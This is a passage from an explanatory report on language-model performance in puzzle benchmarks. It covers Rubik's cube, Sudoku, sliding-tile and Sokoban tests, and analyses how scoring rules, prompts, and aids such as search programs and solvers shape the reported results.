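Two benchmarks from December 2025 with almost the same name break the task into parts. Both use the 3x3x3 cube, which has 54 stickers and about 43 quintillion positions, so their scores don't transfer directly to the 2x2 cube. A quarter turn moves 20 stickers on the 3x3x3 cube, compared with 12 on the 2x2. But the 3x3x3 cube is easier to interpret as text, because each face has a fixed centre that shows which colour belongs there.

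*Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025) tested seven models that can read both images and text. It measured difficulty by solution distance, using an exact solver and counting a half turn as one move. In the reading test, the model received a picture of the unfolded cube and had to name the nine colours on the front face. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole face right in 100% of cases at distance 1 and 84% at distance 3.

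Anand and Shareghi gave seven models a cube one move from solved and asked them to choose the move that solved it from four options. With the cube shown only as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 80% of the time. The other six models scored between 25% and 32%, and random guessing would score 25%. The program could read only 77% of the answers from one of these six, a Qwen3 reasoning model, and the rest counted as wrong. About 42% of its readable answers were correct, so its score of 32% partly measures how well it followed the format.

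Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80% in *Cube Bench* is hard to reconcile with its 31% on one-turn scrambles of the 2x2 cube. Choosing from four moves is easier than choosing from 12, but guessing can explain only a small part of the 80%. The *Cube Bench* prompt also states that the centres identify the faces and explains how to match the letters to them. The model could evidently work out the effect of a turn from text when it had a clear description and enough room to answer. This makes it more likely that the test setup lowered the 2x2 scores.

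The prediction test asked whether a given move would bring the cube closer to solved, take it further away or leave the distance unchanged. On a cube that is one U from solved, for example, U' takes it to a half turn, which still counts as one move, so the distance doesn't change. Some answers are more common than others, so a model can gain points by favouring them. Anand and Shareghi corrected for this with Cohen's kappa:

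κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of correct answers and c is the share that would be correct by chance, given how often the model uses each answer. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 79% of the time at distance 1, with a kappa of 0.68, and 62% at distance 3, with a kappa of 0.44. No other model had a kappa above 0.09. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 32% to 41% as the cubes got harder, mainly because it usually answered that a move would make things worse, which is true more often on harder cubes.

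For longer solutions, the model saw the current cube as both text and a picture at each step and chose from four moves. The game ended at the first move that made no progress. The score was the average share of steps the model got right, with unreached steps counted as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 90% at distance 1 to 10% at the greatest distance tested, while the open-weight models' scores fell from 20–26% to 6–9%.

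Anand and Shareghi describe this as a collapse in every model, but the scoring rule produces much of the fall by itself. If a model has the same chance p of choosing well at each of d steps, its expected score is

(p + p² + … + p^d) / d

A guesser with p = 0.25 would score 25% at distance 1 and 11% at distance 3. The open-weight models did no better than this at either distance, so they showed no skill that could decline with distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy per step did decline, since a model that stayed 90% accurate at each step would score 81% at distance 3.

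The results on recovering from mistakes are the least certain. Each model had six more attempts after its first mistake on a cube that started three moves from solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro went on to solve 40% of these cubes, and no other model solved more than 8%. But the published margin of error for the 40% runs from 12% to 77%, which is what two successes in five games would give. No model recovered with a single move, but this was rarely possible. A mistake doesn't bring the cube closer to solved, so one move can be enough only if the model made its mistake when the cube was one move away.

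### Reasoning and search programs

Gao and colleagues gave each model the cube as a string of 54 letters and let it make quarter turns, look at the result and write programs. They also used an exact solver to choose cubes by solution distance, with five cubes at each of eight distances. The near cubes were one to four moves from solved, and the far ones 8, 12, 16 or 20. In a separate experiment on the near cubes, they stopped the models from writing programs, so that each had to work out its own lists of turns. These are some of the results for the 20 near cubes:

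| Model | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 25% |
| Grok-4 | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 0% |

With 20 cubes, each cube counts for five percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be chance. GPT-5's drop from 75% to 25% without programs is too large to be chance. When it could write programs, it averaged about 86,000 turns per near cube because its programs tried sequences automatically. The 75% therefore mainly measures how well it writes a search program, while the 25% is closer to a test of its own reasoning. Grok-4 averaged fewer than four turns per cube, and its score did not fall without programs.

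No model solved any of the far cubes. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a basic inability to track the cube's state over many moves. But the models could look at the cube after every turn, and a search program tracks the state exactly. The size of the search better explains GPT-5's failures. There are about 430 million sequences of eight quarter turns, and GPT-5 made an average of 438,000 turns on the far cubes.

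Feedback on progress had mixed effects. When each turn also returned the change in the number of correct stickers, GPT-5's score on the near cubes fell from 75% to 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 5% to 25%. A progress measure based on the layer-by-layer method lowered GPT-5's score to 50%. Neither model solved a far cube with any form of feedback. This fits the weakness of sticker counts described earlier, since a good solution often reduces the number of correct stickers before increasing it.

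Gao and colleagues then gave three of the models a ready-made solver. When the solver accepted the 54 letters as they stood, all three solved every near and far cube. Another version expected the faces in a different order, so the model had to rearrange the letters first:

| Model | Near cubes | Far cubes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 85% |

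The cubes were the same and the solver did all the planning, so any drop in performance came from converting one notation to the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on about a third of the cubes for this reason alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on cubes farther from the solved state than on nearer ones, which again shows that difficulty depended little on solution length.

### The 2x2 cube as a search problem

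The failures on far cubes should not recur in a 2x2 test that allows programs. Every position is at most 14 quarter turns from solved, so a program can search seven turns forward from the scramble and seven back from the solved state until the two searches meet. Only about 45,000 positions lie within seven turns of any starting point. Running both searches takes fewer turns than GPT-5 used on an average far cube.

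Learning systems much simpler than a language model can also solve the 2x2 cube. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a program that combined trial-and-error learning with search to solve the 2x2 cube perfectly and the 3x3 cube partly. *Everything of Thoughts* pairs a language model with a search program on the 2x2 cube. The cube therefore tests a language model's reasoning only when the model works without such help.

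The cube scores from 2025 are probably a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do unaided. In the sliding-tile test in the previous section, some of these models wrote error-free solutions of over 100 moves. However, sliding a tile changes only two squares, while turning one face of the cube moves 12 stickers, so the result does not show how many turns they could track. A fair test would give the model a clear map of the 24 stickers, choose positions by the fewest moves needed to solve them, and accept a solved cube in any orientation.

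## Filling a Sudoku grid by deduction

Sudoku needs little of the state tracking that makes the cube hard, because the solver has no sequence of moves to simulate and can fill the cells in any order. The hard part is proving which digit belongs in each cell. A solver who guesses may have to erase the guess and everything that followed from it.

### Elimination and a guess on a 4x4 grid

The puzzle below has five clues and 11 empty cells.

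```
1 . | . .
. 4 | . .
----+----
. . | . 3
. . | 2 1
```

The usual shorthand for the cell in row 3, column 3 is r3c3, counting from one. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) describes how a Sudoku solver keeps track of each empty cell's candidates, the digits that could still go there. In this grid, three cells have a single candidate at the start: r2c4 (2), r3c3 (4) and r4c2 (3). The other eight empty cells have two each.

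One way to finish by elimination starts at r3c3, which must be 4 because the other three cells of its block hold 1, 2 and 3. Column 3 now has a 4 and a 2, and row 1 has a 1, so r1c3 is 3. That leaves 1 for r2c3, the last empty cell in the column. Row 2 has a 4 and a 1, and column 4 has a 3, so r2c4 is 2. The top-right block then lacks only a 4, which goes in r1c4. Row 1 lacks only a 2, which goes in r1c2, and r2c1 is 3, the last digit missing from its block. Row 4 lacks 3 and 4, and column 2 already has a 4, so r4c2 is 3 and r4c1 is 4. By the same reasoning, r3c2 is 1 and r3c1 is 2.

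```
1 2 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

Suppose a solver begins at r1c2, where the candidates are 2 and 3, and guesses 3. Row 1 then has 1 and 3, and column 3 has a 2, so r1c3 must be 4. The last cell of row 1 must be 2, and r2c1 must also be 2 because its block already has 1, 3 and 4. All four digits obey the rules, but r2c4 now has 2 and 4 in its row and 1, 2 and 3 in its column, so no digit fits there. The solver has to erase all four digits and put 2 in r1c2, after which elimination fills the rest.

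The contradiction depends on the 1 in the opposite corner, r4c4. Without that clue, guessing 3 would have led to a second complete and legal grid.

A language model that writes the finished grid directly, row by row, has to fill in r1c2 almost immediately. Deducing that digit from the clues requires deducing another first, such as the 3 in r4c2. A reasoning model can deduce the digits in whatever order suits the puzzle before writing out the grid.

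Language models have been particularly weak at withdrawing a wrong guess. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) tested general-purpose models on 1,000 Sudokus and slower reasoning models on ten, in three encodings. None produced a correct grid. The reasoning models followed solving strategies more systematically than the general-purpose models but did not revise wrong inferences. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent every attempt on intermediate steps and never gave a final answer. The reasoning models were tested on only ten puzzles, but their failure to solve any is still informative about models of that year.

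### Why 4x4 grids no longer separate models

Standard 4x4 Sudokus have become too easy to show which models are better. Only 288 complete 4x4 grids exist, and a solver who overlooks a deduction can usually test a guess in a few lines. In Wang and colleagues' suite, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-120B both solved every puzzle. The chip maker Cerebras left the 4x4 scores of Qwen-8B and its successors out of *from zero to sudoku hero an rl adventure* because those models solved all the puzzles. Once several models score 100% on a test, any remaining errors are as likely to come from the answer format as from the reasoning.

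Larger grids are one remedy. Another is to change the rules, which made even 4x4 grids hard for the best models of early 2025.

### Sudoku-Bench and the break-in

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) collects puzzles whose rules go beyond the standard ones. In a Killer Sudoku, the digits in an outlined cage add up to a given total without repeating. Digits on a thermometer increase from cell to cell, and digits along an arrow add up to the digit in the circle at its base. A dot between two cells can mean that their digits are consecutive or that one is double the other. In some puzzles, the solver has to work out part of a rule, such as an unknown total that every cage shares.

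Puzzle designers combine such rules in new ways, and many of their grids start with few digits or none. The solver then has to find a break-in, the first deduction that makes progress possible. Seely and colleagues explain one from *Ascension*, an empty 9x9 grid that combines arrows with a ban on equal digits a chess knight's move apart:

1. The digit in the circle at r4c6 has to appear somewhere in the block above. The column, the circle's own arrow and the knight rule exclude every cell there except r1c4 and r1c5, which lie on the next circle's arrow. The same pattern links the other circles.
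2. A digit on an arrow is smaller than the digit in its circle, so the five circles must increase from the lower left to the upper right.
3. The second circle is the sum of two arrow digits, one of which equals the first circle, itself a sum of two digits. The second circle is therefore a sum of three digits, and three larger digits have to follow it. Seely and colleagues conclude that it must be 6, which makes the last three circles 7, 8 and 9.

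An expert took about four and a half minutes to find this break-in and finished the puzzle in about 35 minutes. *Ascension* is rated only two stars out of five for difficulty, but none of the language models made any progress on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the constraints correctly but soon started guessing. In the 4x4 example, a wrong guess led to a contradiction after three more digits. On an empty 9x9 grid, a contradiction can take much longer to appear, and the solver has far more guesses to try.

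Guessing can work once deduction has narrowed the possibilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved *Sumthings*, a 6x6 variant in which block borders divide each blue line into segments with equal sums. Each of two lines had a segment sum of 10 or 11, because four different digits add up to at least 10 and two different digits from 1 to 6 add up to at most 11. The model ruled out two of the four combinations, then tried digits in the remaining two until only one grid was left.

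### Puzzle sets and ways of answering

Sudoku-Bench has three sets of puzzles. The main one, challenge_100, has 15 grids of 4x4, 15 of 6x6 and 70 of 9x9. Eighty are variants, and the other 20 are difficult standard Sudokus from Nikoli, the Japanese publisher that popularised the puzzle. Those 20 also belong to the second set, nikoli_100, which has 100 handmade standard Sudokus. The third set, ctc, has 2,565 variants that the hosts of the YouTube channel *Cracking the Cryptic* have solved on video. Seely and colleagues did not check the text of each ctc puzzle by hand, and some puzzles are ambiguous without a picture, so this set is less suitable for scoring.

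The prompt contains the rules, the grid and a text description that locates every line, dot and arrow by cell coordinates. Seely and colleagues chose text because most models with vision, including o3, struggled to turn a picture of a 9x9 puzzle into accurate coordinates.

Seely and colleagues asked models for the whole solution at once and also tested them in a step-by-step mode, in which the models gave at least one digit per turn and then saw the updated board. The models could not take a digit back, and the first wrong one ended the attempt. The prompt kept the puzzle and only the five most recent replies, so a model could lose an early deduction it needed later. A step-by-step prompt reproduced in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details* includes advice to look for forced digits and a reminder that the solution is unique.

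### The first scores and the kinds of failure

These are some of the scores from May 2025, with one attempt per puzzle:

| Model | 4x4, one reply | 4x4, step by step | 6x6, one reply | 9x9, one reply | All 100, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 73.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 73.3% | 13.3% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
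| DeepSeek R1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the smallest grids. Of the 14 puzzles that o3-mini solved in one reply, 11 were 4x4. In the step-by-step mode, no model completed a 6x6 grid.

Seely and colleagues' figures don't show the slight improvement they report for the step-by-step mode on the smaller puzzles. Among the ten models that solved any 4x4 puzzle, four did better step by step, five did worse and one did the same. With 15 puzzles, one extra solution adds 6.7 percentage points, so most of these differences could be chance. The step-by-step mode is also stricter in one respect, because submitting a wrong digit ends the attempt, while a model that works out the whole grid before replying can find a mistake and start again.

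Claude 3.5 Haiku, another language model, sorted the wrong answers by type. The most common was a wrong grid presented with confidence. Others were abandoned attempts, false complaints that the puzzle lacked information, and claims that its rules contradicted each other. Seely and colleagues suspect the complaints about missing information arise because variants often start with far fewer digits than a standard Sudoku.

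Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company behind the benchmark, reports that a model can place digits in steps that look consistent, then meet a contradiction near the end. It then either presents the nearly complete but incorrect grid or wrongly concludes that the puzzle is impossible. In the 4x4 example, a model might reach r2c4, find that no digit fits, and conclude that the clues are wrong rather than its earlier guess.

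GPT-5 later raised the best score to 33%, about double the previous record, according to the newsletter Generative AI Art in late 2025. Only 30 of the 100 puzzles are smaller than 9x9, so GPT-5 must have solved at least three 9x9 puzzles. o3-mini had already solved two, so the newsletter is wrong to call GPT-5 the first AI to solve a full 9x9 Sudoku, though it might have been the first to solve a 9x9 variant. Several generations of stronger models have followed GPT-5, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do in December 2026. Sakana AI publishes newer results in the benchmark's code repository.

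### Small networks trained only on Sudoku

Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), compared language models with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on the nikoli_100 set. HRM is a recurrent network, meaning that it applies the same layers repeatedly to its own stored state. It receives the 81 cells and returns 81 digits without writing any text in between. Inside, it keeps two sets of numbers, z_L and z_H, and updates them at different speeds:

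z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once every T steps

x is the puzzle, and f_L and f_H are small transformers. The fast state z_L can change many times while z_H stays fixed, then z_H updates using the result and a new round begins. The network can therefore revise any cell at any point, whereas a language model cannot change a digit it has already written in its answer.

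HRM had trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection chosen to need a lot of search. It solved 98 of the 100 Nikoli puzzles. These are the language models' results:

| Model | Complete grid in one reply | One digit per turn | Average correct digits before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% | 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% | 4.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0.60 |

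The averages in the last column combine uneven results. The puzzles have about 56 empty cells, so the four that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished account for nearly half of its 4.87 average. On the other 96, it placed fewer than three correct digits on average before making an error or stopping.

The test setup probably lowered the language models' scores. Karasawa and Ichikawa limited each reply to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of what Monti and colleagues allowed for a straight Sokoban corridor. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually reached the limit when it had to give the whole grid, and it solved nothing until Karasawa and Ichikawa removed the limit for that test. They report enabling extended reasoning only for Gemini.

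Nikoli puzzles that are hard for people were easy for HRM, but it solved only 55% of the 422,790 puzzles in the larger Sudoku-Extreme test. HRM has up to 16 rounds to settle on an answer. It needed an average of 3.3 for the Nikoli puzzles it solved and 5.6 for those it solved in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. Nikoli's designers build their puzzles around an elegant deduction, while the makers of Sudoku-Extreme selected puzzles on which a solver program has to backtrack often. The number of clues doesn't distinguish these two kinds of difficulty, since the average number of empty cells is almost the same in both collections (55.7 for Nikoli and 55.8 for Sudoku-Extreme).

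Karasawa and Ichikawa checked that none of the Nikoli puzzles appears in Sudoku-Extreme. They compared the grids as strings, so they would have missed a copy with its digits swapped, but such copies could hardly explain a score of 98% when there were only 1,000 training puzzles.

Later networks do better on Sudoku-Extreme. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaces HRM's two modules with a single small network that updates both states. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) describes a version with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that solves about 86% of the puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a model that reaches 94.2% from 1,000 training puzzles, though it applies its network up to 35,000 times to a single test puzzle. Another model reaches 97.5% after training on 3.8 million puzzles. Models reported as using 1,000 training puzzles usually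 train on about a million grids, because the usual recipe adds 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.

These networks' scores measure a different ability from a language model's Sudoku score. HRM learned one set of rules from examples and can't read another. If a designer adds an arrow, HRM needs new training data, whereas a language model needs only another sentence in its prompt. Karasawa and Ichikawa chose the standard Nikoli puzzles because the variants also test whether a model can interpret a written rule. HRM's 98% shows that a small network can learn to satisfy one fixed set of constraints without writing out its reasoning. The language models' results measure whether a general system can apply rules it has just read, which it may fail to do even when a specialised network solves the same puzzles easily.

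### Single moves

Researchers can see where deduction fails by asking a model for one digit instead of the whole grid. In *Sudoku Sage*, Gillespie, Serov and colleagues (2026) showed a language model a board as text, asked for a single move, and checked it against the solution. The model received no list of candidates and no feedback. Its accuracy was high when few cells were empty and fell sharply as more cells were empty.

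A model that can spot a missing digit but struggles to combine constraints would be expected to do well on nearly full grids, where some row or block usually lacks only one digit. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) found a similar skill in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model trained for the study to write out solved grids without any reasoning. With one or two cells left blank, at least one of the model's 32 attempts was correct on more than 99% of the puzzles.

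Single-move accuracy needs a baseline, because a guess that avoids repeating a digit is often right. In the 4x4 puzzle above, three empty cells have one candidate and eight have two. A player who randomly picks an empty cell and one of its candidates will be right 7 times in 11, or 64% of the time, without further deduction. The same player would almost never fill all 11 cells correctly unless most of them were forced. On a sparse 9x9 grid, where cells have more candidates, this method would score much lower, so part of the fall in accuracy occurs because guessing is harder.

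### Correct grids with poor explanations

A correct grid doesn't show how the model found it. *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* tested this on 6x6 Sudokus. The researchers removed clues from each puzzle until removing any other would have allowed a second solution. Four open-weight models solved at most one of 2,293 puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 59 of a sample of 100.

Three experts then judged o1-preview's explanations for 20 puzzles, 13 of which it had solved. Two experts rated each explanation, which gave 40 ratings per question:

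| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it justify the solution? | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Is it clear and detailed? | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Does it teach a solving strategy? | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45% |

The model often named a correct digit without giving a reason for it, and it misused basic Sudoku terms. Only two of the 40 ratings for justification were "Yes". Seven of the 20 explanations accompanied wrong grids, which no explanation could justify, but at least 24 of the 26 ratings for solved puzzles were also "Maybe" or "No".

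The study also reports that o1-preview solved every easy and medium puzzle. This probably refers to the 20 puzzles. Easy and medium puzzles make up 93.5% of the full collection, so a model that solved all of them would have scored far more than 59 on a random sample of 100.

The ratings don't show whether the model found the digits through the steps it wrote. OpenAI did not show users o1-preview's full working, so the experts judged the explanation in its reply, which could differ from the reasoning behind the grid. A program could check whether each stated deduction follows from the board at that point, but a model could still find the digits another way and write valid deductions afterwards. A stronger test would change one deduction in the model's working, let the model continue, and see whether the later digits change to match. If they didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that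 step.

### Pencil Puzzle Bench

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) includes Sudoku among other constraint and deduction puzzles. The collection has 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds, and a solver program confirmed that each has exactly one solution. Waugh tested 51 models on 300 of the puzzles, 15 from each of 20 kinds. Contamination is less likely than with most published puzzles because the community that shares these puzzles considers posting solutions bad manners.

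GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort did best on Sudoku, solving five of the 15 puzzles (33.3%). In June 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed 20.0% as the best score for a single reply. Waugh takes the low score as evidence that even a familiar puzzle remains hard for leading models. The score supports that claim only weakly, because the test had just 15 puzzles, one run each and no newer models.

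Technical errors and the answer format could also have made the models look weaker than they were. Across all 300 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 81 in a single reply, for an official score of 27.0%, but timeouts or other technical errors ended another 132 attempts before it answered. It was right on 48% of the puzzles it did answer. The models also had to give their solutions as inputs to a puzzle website, such as a left click at column 3, row 5, so a model could deduce every digit and still fail by converting one into the wrong input.

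Reasoning effort made a large difference. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the 300 puzzles. The number of moves in the solution explained only about 9% of the variation in success, while a measure of how repetitive the moves were explained about 39%.

A specialised network again did far better on Sudoku. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) runs a trained TRM many times with random variation. Its success rate on the benchmark's Sudokus is 97.8%, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Logical Puzzle Solving benchmarks and papers with code*.

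Waugh's program can also check the board after every move and report which rule the model has broken and where. In a second mode, models could make moves, ask for this check and start again. On the same 84 puzzles of various kinds, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved 20.2% in a single reply and 56.0% with the checks. In Sudoku, the checker finds repeated digits, but a wrong guess may not create a repeat. *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), Approximate Labs' release announcement, therefore claims too much for Sudoku when it describes the checks as a test of whether the reasoning process stays valid. In the 4x4 example, the wrong 3 in r1c2 and the next three digits would all pass, and the checker would report a repeat only when the solver forced a fifth digit into r2c4.

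## Adding feedback, search programs and solvers

A program that reports broken rules, like the one in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, leaves most of the work to the model. Other programs list the legal moves, search through the model's suggestions or find the solution themselves. Researchers add such aids either to find out which part of a task a model fails at or simply to get more puzzles solved. In both cases the score belongs to the model and the program together, and its meaning depends on how they divide the work:

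| Aid | What the program does | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | Finds the first mistake and restores the last correct board | Track the board and choose the moves |
| List of legal moves | Tracks the board and applies the rules | Choose the moves |
| Worked corrections | Corrects the model's mistakes on practice puzzles | Everything on the test puzzle |
| Search program | Keeps the positions and decides which to explore | Suggest or judge moves |
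| Planner | Finds the whole solution | Describe the puzzle correctly |
| Program by the model | Finds the whole solution | Write correct code |

### Error messages and lists of legal moves

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one blank space on a 3x3 board, and the player slides tiles into the blank until they are in order. It has 181,440 solvable positions, none of which needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models the same 50 positions, spread evenly over five difficulty levels, and did not let them run code.

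GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles when the prompt gave only the rules, and 22% when it also included three solved examples that wrote out the board after every move. It solved 30% when the same examples were solved by a simple search, which adds up how far the tiles are from their places and prefers moves that reduce the total. GPT-5-mini never got above 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

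After a failure, the model had up to three more attempts. A program replayed its answer up to the first illegal move or repeated board, and the next attempt started from there. Schepanowski and Ling tested three levels of feedback: no comment, a description of the mistake, or a description plus the length of the shortest remaining solution, which an exact solver had calculated.

One of their printed runs starts from this board:

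```
6 2 1
_ 7 3
5 4 8
```

The model answered with a list of 18 tiles to slide. The first seven (5, 4, 7, 2, 6, 5 and 2) are legal moves and lead to the board below. The eighth move, sliding the 1, is illegal because that tile is not next to the blank.

```
5 6 1
2 _ 3
4 7 8
```

The program showed the model this board, identified the illegal move and gave the length of the shortest solution, 12 moves. The model then answered 6, 1, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 2, 5, 4, 7, 8, which solves the puzzle. This answer is a 6 followed by the rest of its first answer, so the original plan was missing only one move. The feedback may have corrected a slip in tracking or copying without making the model better at planning.

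With the search examples and the fullest feedback, GPT-5-Thinking solved 34 puzzles (68%), up from 15. Each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes, about 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both peaked at nine puzzles, when they were given no comment on their mistakes. Trying again from a correct board helped these two models at least as much as an explanation of what had gone wrong.

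In the last experiment, a program tracked the board. At each turn the model received the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, and had to reply with a single number. It had up to 50 turns. No model solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every game, which ended the attempt, while GPT-5-mini ran out of turns in 68% of its games. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

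The zeros are weaker evidence for this than they look. The prompt shows only one previous move, so the model has no record of the boards it must avoid. It also has to plan again at every turn, and each new plan may undo the last. Llama doesn't reason before it answers, so it couldn't reason at all. The prompt resembles the rules-only version, so the fair comparison for GPT-5-Thinking is with the 8% it scored there, not with 30%. A fall from about four puzzles in 50 to none could be due to chance. A better test of planning would list the boards already visited and let the model keep notes.

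The result is also specific to models from 2025. In Cheng and Ling's later test, three models from 2026 solved all of the larger sliding puzzles in a single reply without aid.

### Worked corrections in the prompt

A model can also get help before the test puzzle begins. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 write its solutions as a series of small steps, such as listing the legal moves from a square or applying a move. A program found the first step that broke the rules, looked up the right result and added it to the prompt as a short example, such as one showing that the player at (3,4) can move only north or south. In Sokoban, the program could also correct the first legal move that was not part of a shortest solution. After 60 practice puzzles, the prompt stayed fixed and the model attempted 100 new puzzles without further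 help.

The table gives the percentage of plans that were legal and the percentage that solved the puzzle, on Sokoban boards with no boxes, where the player only has to walk to a goal, and with one box:

| Help for DeepSeek V3 | No boxes: legal | No boxes: solved | One box: legal | One box: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and board only | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule checker during the test | 21 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
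| Complete solutions to similar puzzles | 25 | 10 | 36 | 15 |
| Small steps, no corrections | 21 | 17 | 19 | 13 |
| Small steps, corrections from 60 puzzles | 63 | 49 | 46 | 20 |

With one box, the corrections raised the share of legal plans from 19% to 46%, far more than chance would produce. The share of puzzles solved rose from 13% to 20%, but with 100 puzzles that could be chance, and complete solutions in the prompt did nearly as well at 15%. More than half of the legal plans didn't solve the puzzle. Kumar and Cohen point out that an example of a legal push doesn't show the model that the same push leads to a deadlock three moves later.

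They also report that the share of legal plans that ran into a trap fell from 50% to 10% after 210 practice puzzles. But they give these figures for the boards without boxes, where the player can always walk back, so it is unclear what counted as a trap.

The corrections may teach the model the layout of a particular board as well as the rules, because the legal moves at (3,4) depend on the walls around that square. If the practice and test puzzles had the same walls, the model could look up facts about the board in the corrections instead of reading them from the grid, and its score would not carry over to a new level. The experiment does show that many illegal plans came from small, local errors that a few examples could prevent, and that preventing them leaves most of the planning undone.

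### Programs that search through the model's suggestions

In Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023), a program prompts the model to propose several possible next steps and rate how promising each one is. The program keeps the best steps and repeats the process from each resulting position. If a branch fails, the program can return to an earlier one.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) restates the method in the terms of ordinary search. The program gives each position the value

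f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken so far and h is an estimate of how many remain, and it explores the position with the lowest f next. In a Blocksworld example, the language model proposes three continuations. The program drops one of them and calculates f for the other two, and an external simulator confirms that the better one reaches the goal. The model has supplied the ideas, while the program has kept the positions, chosen the order of the search and recognised the solution.

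Kumar and Cohen also asked DeepSeek V3 to imagine and prune the branches within its own reply, without the program, and it solved none of the one-box Sokoban puzzles.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything of Thoughts*, handed the search itself to a separately trained neural network and used the language model mainly to check the result. They tested this on 183 scrambled 2x2 cubes. They scrambled each with five random turns, and all of them had solutions of at most four moves. The solver could make quarter and half turns of the up, right and front faces, which gives nine possible moves. The network has about a million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a language model, and it learned from 1,000 other cubes. The method works as follows:

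1. The program tries out sequences of turns from the scrambled cube. In each position *s*, it picks the turn *a* with the highest value of Q(s,a) + w × P(s,a) × √(N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))). Q is the average result of that turn so far, P is the network's estimate of how likely the turn is to be right, N counts earlier visits, and w is a fixed weight. Turns that the program has rarely tried get a bonus.
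2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates how good that position is, and the program uses the estimate to update Q for every turn that led there.
3. After 20 trials, the program makes the turn it tried most often and starts again from the new position.
4. It writes the chosen turns as text, with the cube's colours after each one, and asks GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to look for a mistake.
5. If the language model finds one, the program goes back to the position before the mistake and searches again, this time with 500 trials. After up to three such revisions, the language model writes the answer.

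These are the shares of cubes solved:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping three branches | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| Network and search, no language model | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Full method without revision | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Full method, one revision | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| Full method, three revisions | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| Without revision, last turn withheld | 5.5% | 6.0% |

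Without revision, the language models did not improve on the network and the search, which solved 85 cubes. GPT-4, which received their solutions, solved 84. When Ding and colleagues withheld the last turn, leaving GPT-4 to find one move, it solved 11. Guessing at random among the nine possible turns would be expected to solve about nine of the 84.

Revision nearly doubled the score, but it also gave the search 25 times as many trials per turn. Ding and colleagues report no run in which the search had 500 trials without the language model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model's checking. A short program could do the same check, because a list of turns that fails to solve the cube leaves its colours mixed. GPT-3.5 also did as well as the stronger GPT-4, which suggests that the language model's task was not demanding.

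Solving the cubes didn't require a trained network either. A program that never turned the same face twice in a row would need to try at most 9 + 54 + 324 + 1,944 = 2,331 sequences to find a solution. The 84% is a result for the whole system, not evidence that GPT-4 could solve a cube. The 19.6% for Tree of Thoughts is better evidence of GPT-4's ability, because GPT-4 suggested and judged the moves itself, though it needed about 57 calls per cube.

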